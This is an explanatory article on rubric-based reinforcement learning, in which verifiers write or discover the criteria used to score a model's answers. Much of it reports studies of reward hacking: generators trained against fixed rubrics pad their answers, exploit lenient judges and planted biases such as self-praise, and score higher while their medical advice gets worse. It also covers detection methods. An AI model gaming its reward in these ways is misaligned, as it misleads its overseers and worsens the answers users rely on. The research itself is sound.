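# Verifiers that discover their own criteria in generator-verifier training

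## What it means for a verifier to find its own criteria

In generator-verifier training, a language model called the generator writes answers and a verifier scores them. After each round, training makes the generator more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it works best where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program's tests. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that these automatic checks make the training reliable but also confine it to tasks with a clear right answer.

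Medical advice, essays and research reports have no single correct answer to check against, so the verifier needs a standard of quality. People can write that standard before training starts, but a growing number of systems let the verifier work it out from the task, the generator's answers, expert examples or earlier versions of the generator.

### The parts of a verifier

Suppose a parent asks, "My six-year-old has a fever. What should I do?" The generator, which many papers call the policy, writes several answers. A second model, the criteria writer, lists what a good answer should do: name the warning signs that call for urgent care, give a safe dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) for the child's weight, and recommend plenty of fluids. Each item is a criterion, and the list is a rubric, which usually gives each criterion a weight. A third model, the judge, reads an answer and marks each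 criterion as met or not met.

One model can do several of these jobs, but they are separable skills. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trained a small criteria writer and paired it with a range of judges from two model families. With every judge, its criteria worked better than those of an untrained model four times its size. (The paper calls its judge the "verifier", as many do.)

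A judge is a language model, so it can be wrong about a drug dose. A validator is a check outside the trained models, such as looking up the dose in a drug reference or running code. In *RLAC*, a model predicts the most likely fault in an answer, and an external validator checks whether the fault is there.

The criteria themselves may be good or bad, and the anchor is the evidence for deciding which. For the fever question, the anchor could be a pediatrician's own answer or a preference pair, meaning two answers to the same question with the better one marked by the pediatrician.

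### From a constitution to a learned scorer

The simplest design uses one list of criteria for every prompt. Such a list is often called a constitution, and its items are general: be helpful, be honest, avoid harm. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a constitution as a prior, P(R), which is a distribution over possible criteria before anyone has seen the prompt. A rubric for a particular prompt x comes from the conditional distribution P(R | x), which represents what matters for that prompt, for example when a parent asks about a fever. On this view, constitutions and rubrics are the same kind of object and differ only in how much the prompt has shaped them. The notation is useful for sorting methods, but as Shan and Shao say, it does not describe what most systems compute, since most criteria writers produce one list and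 attach no probabilities to it.

A general list of criteria, such as a constitution, can't include everything that matters for each specific question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, once with a generic list ("response is concise") and once with a separate list for each prompt. The model did worse with the generic list. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe course is to start with about 150. Under the rubric for this question, an answer earns 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending the lower dose and 4 for explaining why a full correction is risky.

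Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model a reference answer and had it write these lists, with 7 to 20 criteria in each. Experts can also write them by hand. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots. Either way, the list for each prompt stays fixed once training begins.

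*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds to the list of criteria while the generator trains. At each training step, a language model compares answers from the current generator with answers from an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria.

Another design, the reward model, has no written list of criteria. It is a network that learns from many preference pairs to give any answer a numerical score. Its criteria exist only in its weights, where nobody can read them, and Wolfe warns that they may turn out to be length or formatting.

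A verifier discovers its criteria if it derives them itself, in words or in its weights, and may revise them. Criteria are fixed if they are final before training or checking begins, as in a constitution or the HealthBench lists. The open list of Rezaei and colleagues is discovered. A reward model also discovers its criteria, in a form nobody can inspect, though the case for calling them discovered is weaker if developers train the model once and then freeze it.

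The lists of Gunjal and colleagues are hard to classify. A model derived them, which resembles discovery, but it did so without the generator's answers, and the lists stay fixed during training. *Rubricon* (2026) is a harder case. Its pipeline drafts criteria for a task, then collects five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one. A judge marks every answer against every criterion three times, and the pipeline uses the marks to select and prune criteria. Answers therefore shape the list before the list is used. Whether a verifier finds its own criteria is a matter of degree and depends on how much the answers influence the criteria and how late the criteria can still change.

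### How criteria become a score

Gunjal and colleagues compute the score of an answer as a weighted share:

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

In symbols, the score is Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. If the weights in the fever rubric are 3 for the warning signs, 2 for the dose and 1 for fluids, an answer that covers the warning signs and fluids but not the dose has a score of (3 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

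Another answer might cover all three and add that aspirin will do just as well if the paracetamol runs out. Aspirin can trigger Reye's syndrome in children, a rare illness that is sometimes fatal. The answer still scores 6/6 = 1.0 because no criterion mentions aspirin, so the score is wrong even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

The obvious repair is to add a penalty for "recommends aspirin" with a weight of −3. Its effect depends on how the score is calculated. Rezaei and colleagues subtract penalties and divide by the sum of the positive weights, so the aspirin answer gets (6 − 3) / 6 = 0.5. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula that gives credit for avoiding the fault and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The aspirin answer then gets 6/9 = 0.67, and a blank answer gets 3/9 = 0.33 for not recommending aspirin.

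The bigger difficulty is that someone had to think of the aspirin criterion. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the "pitfall" criteria from their rubrics, the trained model still scored 37.2% on HealthBench. They suspect that a model writing criteria in advance is poor at guessing which mistakes another model will make.

They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which did best overall. A judge that rates the answer as a whole can object to the aspirin even if the rubric doesn't mention it. But part of the standard is then in the judge's weights instead of the rubric, so nobody can read that part.

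### How scores become training

Many rubric-based systems feed their scores into group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. The generator writes a group of answers to one prompt, the verifier scores them all, and each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

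Take four answers with scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.6, and the distances from it are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. The squares of these distances average 0.02, whose square root is 0.141. Dividing by that gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. (Conventions for the standard deviation vary, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four would give ±1.22.)

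If all four answers score 0.6, every distance is zero and so is the spread, which leaves zero divided by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, so every advantage comes out as 0 and the generator learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all four answers are perfect or all four fail. This is called advantage collapse. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports it in 28–45% of training batches for models of several sizes trained on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong scoring. Runs that had more of it early on tended to finish with lower accuracy.

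So only score differences within the group affect training. Scores of 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 1.00 produce the same advantages as the wider set above. A criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every score and cancels out, however important it is. A criterion's effect on training depends on its discriminative power, which is how well it separates the answers being compared.

The aspirin answer gets the highest advantage when it is grouped with three safe answers that cover warning signs and fluids but omit the dose. It scores 1.0 and the others score 0.67 each, which gives advantages of +1.73 for the aspirin answer and −0.58 for each of the others. *DeepSeekMath* applies an answer's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, so training reinforces the aspirin sentence as much as the correct dose.

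### The case for discovery

The argument for letting the verifier find its own criteria rests on three claims, which are best treated as hypotheses.

A verifier that discovers its own criteria can catch faults nobody listed. Rezaei and colleagues argue that a list written in advance cannot realistically anticipate every pattern. In their example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that says this and then digresses into the solubility of calcium carbonate gets full marks, as does one that stays on topic. Only someone who had seen the rambling answer would think to write a criterion against it.

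Chen and colleagues cite a more general result that for any finite, fixed list of criteria, there is some true standard of quality with which the list's scores have no correlation. The proof shows only that such a standard exists, not that doctors hold it. The result also applies to a discovered list at any given moment, since that list is finite too. Better evidence for discovering criteria would be a generator that trains on discovered criteria and then scores higher on expert criteria its verifier never saw.

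Another claim is that discovered criteria keep up with the generator. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may not suffice once the generator has changed, and it tries retraining the reward model on fresh answers mixed with 10% of the old data. Written rubrics also become less useful as the generator improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined groups of answers where the training signal had vanished and found that, nearly always, every answer met every criterion. A criterion that asks for warning signs, for instance, no longer helps to rank answers once the generator always includes them.

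Restoring the training signal does not prove that a verifier has found a new criterion, because the signal may contain no information about the answers. He and colleagues added invented scores to collapsed groups just to create spread, and report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) similarly padded groups of all-correct answers with zeros, and every version did worse than plain GRPO (averages of 32.9 to 36.6, against 38.7). The two results conflict, perhaps because He and colleagues also treated groups in which every answer was wrong. Neither method can distinguish one correct answer from another, as a new criterion should.

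The remaining hypothesis is that changing the criteria limits reward hacking, where the generator raises its training score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. A fixed rubric gives the generator an entire training run to find the easiest way to score highly, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents medical answers that got worse as their rubric scores rose. If the criteria change whenever a new trick appears, the trick stops working. This is the least secure of the three hypotheses, because changing the criteria helps only if the new ones measure quality better. It can be tested by checking whether the training score and an outside measure continue to agree over a long run.

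### What decides which criteria are good

A verifier that can revise its criteria can also undergo criteria drift, a change over time in what earns reward. Drift can come from new criteria or from new readings of old ones. Some drift is intended, as when the verifier learns to penalize aspirin. The worrying kind can happen even when the rubric's wording stays the same. Shan and Shao observe that "factual accuracy" means one thing for a generator that is mostly wrong and another for one that is mostly right, and they propose tracking such shifts by re-scoring a frozen set of answers. They also warn of feedback loops, in which the generator and the criteria adapt to each other.

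The other danger is that the criteria are too narrow. They may separate the answers at hand but cover only part of the task, or pick up a feature that merely accompanies quality. Suppose that in one group of answers to the fever question, the two better ones happen to be the only ones longer than 200 words. The criterion "Runs to more than 200 words" would separate them perfectly from the rest and produce strong advantages, even though it has nothing to do with fever. Chen and colleagues report that rubrics written by language models tend to emphasise format and length over things like safety limits.

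For this reason, some researchers keep the answers away from whoever writes the criteria. The annotators for *RubricBench* (2026) wrote theirs from the instruction alone. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems that operate a computer, found that a model that writes and applies a rubric in a single step tailors the criteria to whatever the agent did. Its system therefore writes the rubric before looking at the agent's actions, but afterwards adds criteria for side effects that nobody asked for. This seems hard to avoid, since no list written in advance will name everything an agent should leave alone.

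So something must decide which criteria are good. If another model decides, it needs its own criteria for judging them, and the same problem recurs with each model added. The choice matters because a poor rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 55.6% to 42.9% on a test of judging ability.

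An anchor stops the regress, and anchors differ a good deal in strength. In one comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, a generator trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9% on HealthBench when the model writing the rubrics had seen reference answers and 32.0% when it had not. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, so access to a reference answer mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the rubric.

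In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model applies each new rubric to a preference pair whose better answer is already known, and the system keeps the rubric only if the model picks that answer. A rubric that fails can be revised up to five times. About 87% of rubrics pass at the first attempt, but this is limited evidence that they are good, because a worthless rubric would pass about half the time with only two answers to choose from.

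*EvoRubric* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the original generator to check whether each criterion is valid, and favors batches of criteria whose scores agree with those of other batches. Both checks can catch a plainly silly criterion. But if the original generator wrongly treated aspirin as safe for children, the frozen copy has the same error, and the batches may well agree on it.

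## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed rubric

The case for discovered criteria depends on why fixed ones fail. A better judge will fix the problem if the current one misapplies good criteria, but even a perfect judge can't help if the rubric lacks the criteria that matter. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, tried to separate these two causes.

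### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

Their main generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own fixed rubric. In each field they ran the training twice, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept everything else the same. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why weak ones are common.

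A panel of three larger models that had no part in the training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the results. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and was usually too lenient when it disagreed. In science, 20% of its verdicts were passes that the panel rejected, and 4% were failures that the panel would have passed.

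To measure reward hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues look at what the training judge has just started to credit. They compare checkpoints 25 training steps apart and compute an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

In the fever example, the rubric gives weights of 3 to the warning signs, 2 to the dose and 1 to fluids. At one checkpoint the judge credits only fluids. At the next it credits all three criteria, but the answer's only advice on the dose is to give "an amount suited to the child's weight", and all three panel models mark that criterion as not met. Fluids were already credited, so the newly credited weight is 3 + 2 = 5. Of that, 2 is undeserved, so the rate is 2/5 = 40%. If even one panel model had accepted the dose, the rate would have been zero, so the measure is cautious.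 The published figures pool this calculation over 300 test prompts.

With the weak judge, the rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel found that most of what the judge newly rewarded was missing from the answers. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When larger generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained with the weak judge, the medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

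A share like this can rise because real gains shrink, because false ones grow, or both. The scores suggest that both happened here. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 midway and ended at 0.36, while the judge's own score kept rising.

HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, gives an outside check on the medical runs. The untrained generator scored 0.214. With the weak judge, it reached 0.293 at step 200 but fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The paper says the weak-judge run lost 25% of its gain, but the scores it lists give 19%. Even the weak-judge model finished well above its starting score, though HealthBench is also a rubric.

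The panel members are also language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues checked them against medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and failures and has a maximum of 100. In medicine, the panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5, the strong judge alone 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. The strong judge matches the experts about as well as the panel does, so there is little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree, and some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes.

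Unanimity among three models is also weaker evidence than it sounds. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, cites a finding that nine leading judges err together so often that they amount to about two independent votes. The steep climb with the weak judge is harder to attribute to the panel, since a constant bias would raise the whole curve without making it steeper, but Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

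### How judges misread criteria

Across the four runs, the training judges gave 53,447 credits that the panel unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three kinds of error:

- **Partial credit (36%).** The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some, for example by giving a dose of paracetamol but not the interval between doses.
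- **Reading between the lines (35%).** The judge credits something the answer never states, for example by taking "see a doctor if you are worried" to cover the warning signs.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the exact claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The judge's instructions already required it to fail a criterion if any part was unmet, but a third of all the errors came from passing a criterion with a part missing. Splitting criteria that have several parts into single statements looks more promising than repeating the instruction.

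### Knowing when to stop

Running three large models at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. A generator that has fully internalized a rubric should answer in much the same way whether or not it is given the rubric, and the gap measures how far the generator is from that point.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the generator's instructions and collect ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable the same generator finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

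gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it)

If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. As the generator learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, the gap shrinks toward zero. If it instead learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, its answers stop moving toward those it would write if shown the rubric, and the gap stops closing.

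Within each of the four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in mid-training, always within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, and then stalled or widened. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no signal to stop early. Stopping on time made only a modest difference. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three generator sizes, stopping by the gap lost at most 0.13% on the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping by the judge's score.

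The same experiment shows that the generator learned little of the rubric. Before any training, the generator scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the medical rubric. After training with the weak judge, it never scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

However, the gap can't reveal a bad rubric. It is measured against the generator's own attempt to follow the criteria, so a fault that no criterion mentions, like recommending aspirin for a child, may not affect it at all.

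### What the rubric leaves out

To look for missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

The judges and the answers were the same both times, so the reversal must come from what the judges were looking for. When they rated without rubrics on a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

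The make-up of the rubrics may explain the harm. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation. They did not retrain the model on a better-balanced rubric to see whether the harm went away.

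The judges without rubrics also had criteria, so the experiment really compares a long, specific list of criteria with a short, general one. The judges' instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Their scale for factual correctness also counted false claims instead of measuring their share, so a longer answer could lose points even if its sentences were just as accurate on average. The instructions therefore accounted for part of the judges' preference for the untrained model. That preference is reasonable for medical advice, where five false claims are worse than two regardless of the answer's length.

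Training with a stronger judge reduced the drop in the overall rating without rubrics but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reproduces the reversal and traces it to another cause, the weighted sum. When each criterion earns its points separately, a model can make up for a missed decision by earning points on easier criteria. In the paper's example, which is similar to the fever question, a trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

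Across such cases, the model's score on physicians' criteria that it had not trained on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but grouped the criteria, giving points only if an answer met all the criteria in a group, the score after training was 34.9. Letting the judge rate the whole list at once gave 36.7, while cutting the answers' length by 42% gave only 27.1.

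So the arithmetic accounts for roughly a third of the loss, and that third can be recovered without rewording the criteria. This test doesn't explain the rest, some of which may come from missing criteria. The paper's full method also adds a "failure clause" to each group, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points. Each clause is in effect a new criterion, and removing the clauses lowered performance by 2.3 points.

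Training against a fixed rubric does not always do harm. When the same researchers trained models on writing rubrics, two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model almost every time. In science, the two judges disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. A researcher using only one judge would have reported a clear success or a clear failure, depending on the judge.

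### What discovered criteria could repair

Discovery could fix the part of the problem caused by missing criteria. A criteria writer that reads the 5,800-character answers can add "puts the urgent advice first" or "leaves out unrelated conditions", which nobody thought to require of the shorter answers. Rezaei and colleagues update the rubric during training. Mahmoud and colleagues name this as a next step but did not try it. Another option is to repair rubrics before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does.

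Discovering new criteria helps much less when the judge misapplies criteria, because the same judge applies the new ones. Wording them more simply could help a little. But a simple criterion such as "contains no false medical statements" can still be hard to apply, and a judge that doesn't know the right dose will pass a wrong one under any rubric. Fixing that requires a stronger judge or a validator. Adding criteria also leaves the score a weighted sum, so a model can still outweigh a penalty for burying the urgent advice by including extras that earn points.

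### Scoring a random part of the rubric

As an alternative to discovering new criteria, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing rubric but ignores a random share of its criteria at each training step. The name comes from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. The method scores all answers in a GRPO group on the same reduced rubric so that their scores are comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra compute.

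Leaving out criteria at random is meant to make single tricks unreliable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both keep an average lead of 2 points. But the lead that depends on one criterion is either 4 or 0, while the broader lead usually falls between 1 and 3. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from the trick than from the broader improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and don't claim to have proven it.

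They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to HealthBench's hard questions for medicine and to questions from a benchmark called ResearchQA for science. The science training data also came from ResearchQA, so the science results count only the 368 test questions that were not in the training data. Without dropout, the two judges' scores again diverged. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter model's score with the outside judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score with the training judge climbed to 72%. The table gives the outside judge's scores, where "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

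| Generator | Field | No dropout, peak | No dropout, late | 30% dropped, late | 50% dropped, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

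Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. In every row, the model without dropout was better at its peak than the dropout models were later on, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain more from that than from dropout. Finding that moment requires either an outside judge, which here cost 20 times as much as the training judge, or a signal like the self-internalization gap.

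The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues repeated one dropout setting, the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The six- to seven-point science gains at 8B are more convincing, though they too come from single runs.

Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing in different words, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which added 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons.

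Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. In medicine it ended at 27.0, below the 28.2 of plain training. They suspect that it concentrates pressure on the criteria the generator is learning to game. They tested a simplified version in a single run, so the result doesn't settle how well the method works. It is still relevant here because many systems that discover criteria also favor those that separate answers well, and a criterion can do that because the generator has found a way to cheat on it in some answers.

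Dropout can't supply a missing criterion, since if the full rubric omits aspirin, every subset of it does too. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by adding a second judge that scores each answer without the rubric. An answer that scores much better with the rubric than without it has less influence on training. The method applies this discount before computing the group's average, so that a suspicious score doesn't lower the other answers' advantages. In medical training, the score from a third judge that wasn't used in training rose from 0.271 to 0.317. However, the second judge's standard remains unwritten, as with any judge that rates answers as a whole.

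### Planting a bias on purpose

It is hard to tell from ordinary training runs what causes reward hacking, because a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows when the generator begins to exploit one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant a single known bias. Their testbed, CHERRL, has two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. The other checks only for one feature, such as a sentence in which the answer praises itself, and adds 0.5 if it finds it. The generator trains on the sum, while the researchers track the two scores separately.

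They planted each of four biases (for certain words, a set format, a warm tone and self-praise) in two kinds of task, medical conversations and instruction following. The generator exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, but at very different times. In medical conversations, it adopted the warm tone by step 68 but self-praise only by step 460. It never exploited the tone bias in instruction following or the format bias in medical conversations, although the bonus was available throughout.

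When hacking starts seems to depend on whether the exploited feature already occurs in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers and below 1 if it is rarer there. The ratio was 1.02 for the warm tone in medicine and 0.57 for self-praise. Across the six runs, hacking mostly started later when the ratio was lower. Six runs are few, but a plausible explanation is that training reinforces whatever features accompany good answers, and the generator then learns that they are rewarded on their own. If so, a narrow criterion that rewards a feature merely associated with quality is likely to be exploited early.

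Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the generator can learn to trigger the errors. In one experiment they review, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, and a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, a verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. An average agreement rate, such as the strong judge's 92%, does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

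Wang and colleagues also tested whether the training logs alone are enough to tell when hacking began. They built an agent that sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not which part of a score is the bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, and counts how often it appears at different steps to narrow down when the hacking began. The better version of the agent was off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. A simpler monitor that read samples from 16 evenly spaced steps, each in isolation, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores did not help.

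Rezaei and colleagues also compare earlier and later answers to find new criteria, so the comparison that exposes a shortcut could supply a criterion that penalizes it. CHERRL's shortcuts are easy cases, however, because stock phrases and self-praise are simple to count once someone suspects them. A similar count would not reveal a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph. Here too, the rubric judge used to measure true quality is a model. Two of the researchers checked its scores at 24 sampled steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

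## DeepSeek-GRM: a judge that writes its principles before scoring

The rubrics in those experiments were fixed before training began. DeepSeek-GRM, a judge from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, writes new criteria for every set of answers it reads. Zijun Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), along with its training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning. GRM stands for generative reward model, which writes out an evaluation instead of only returning a number. The anchor is a large collection of prompts whose best answer is already labeled.

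### From the prompt to the scores

A single model does all the work in one piece of text. It reads the prompt and the answers, then:

1. writes its principles (the paper's word for criteria), with a weight for each;
2. writes a critique that compares the answers under those principles;
3. gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which a simple program extracts from the end of the text.

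Suppose the judge receives two answers to the fever question. Both give the warning signs and recommend fluids. Answer A also gives the correct dose of paracetamol but recommends aspirin as a substitute, while answer B leaves out the dose. The judge might write "safe for a child (50%), names the warning signs (30%), clear (20%)", criticize answer A for recommending aspirin, and score A 3 and B 7. Nobody had to list aspirin beforehand, but the judge must have learned that it is dangerous for children.

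DeepSeek-GRM writes its scores directly instead of computing them from the weights, so nothing forces the numbers to follow from the principles above them.

### Do principles help an untrained judge?

Before training anything, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles improve existing models' verdicts. They used Chat Hard, a set of 456 deliberately tricky comparisons from the RewardBench benchmark, and IFEval, a set about following precise instructions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judge picked the labelled answer.

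| Judge | Test | No principles | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | IFEval | 56.3 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written principles barely help, while filtered ones help significantly. Three of the four rows fit that summary. The exception is Gemma on Chat Hard, where self-written principles raised the score by 4.9 points, or about 22 more correct comparisons. GPT-4o gained only about 8 from the filtered principles. Perhaps a weaker judge benefits from having to state criteria that a stronger one already applies without stating them, but two models are too few to tell.

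The filtered column also needs careful interpretation. GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers with them, and the filter kept the principles whose scores agreed with the ground truth. For a benchmark question the ground truth is its label, so the filter appears to have used the labels of the same items on which the researchers then measured accuracy. If so, 77.8 and 68.0 are an upper limit to aim for, because a judge in use has no correct labels with which to select its principles.

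### Training with labelled answers

Self-Principled Critique Tuning is meant to teach the model to write the useful principles without that help. The main version starts from Gemma-2-27B and trains it in two stages.

The first is a form of rejection sampling. The model writes three evaluations for each labelled prompt, and the researchers discard any that fail to give the best answer the highest score. They also drop prompts where all three evaluations are right, because these are too easy to teach the model much. They then train the model to imitate the remaining evaluations, mixed with ordinary instruction-following data.

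On some prompts the model rarely identifies the best answer. Liu and colleagues therefore add hinted sampling, in which they tell the model which answer is best and keep its evaluation if its scores agree with the hint. But a model that has been told the best answer can skip the work of identifying it. The researchers saw such shortcuts in the critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, and took them as a reason to add a second stage without hints.

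That stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The judge is now the model in training, and its reward depends only on its scores:

reward = +1 if the labelled best answer has the highest score, −1 otherwise

A tie for first place earns a reward of −1. Suppose the label favors answer B and the judge writes three evaluations, scoring A and B at 8 and 6 in the first, 3 and 7 in the second, and 7 and 6 in the third. Only the second ranks B higher, so the rewards are −1, +1 and −1, and the advantages are −0.71, +1.41 and −0.71. If the second evaluation is the one with the principle about safety, training makes that principle more likely. Any other principle in the same evaluation, even a bad one, gets the same credit.

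### Voting over several sets of principles

The judge can also write several evaluations of the same answers after training, each with its own principles, and add up the scores. With the three evaluations above, the vote goes like this:

| Evaluation | Main principle | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete instructions | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | Medicines safe for a child | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | Clear and well organized | 7 | 6 |
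| Total | | 18 | 19 |

Two of the three evaluations score A higher, but B has the higher total because the evaluation that took the aspirin into account scored A far below B. Adding scores preserves the strength of an objection, which a majority vote would ignore, but it also lets one badly mistaken evaluation outweigh two sound ones. Liu and colleagues argue that each set of principles is a different viewpoint, so more sets should give a more accurate picture, and the total also has a finer scale than a single score from 1 to 10. They shuffle the answers before each evaluation so that position does not decide the result.

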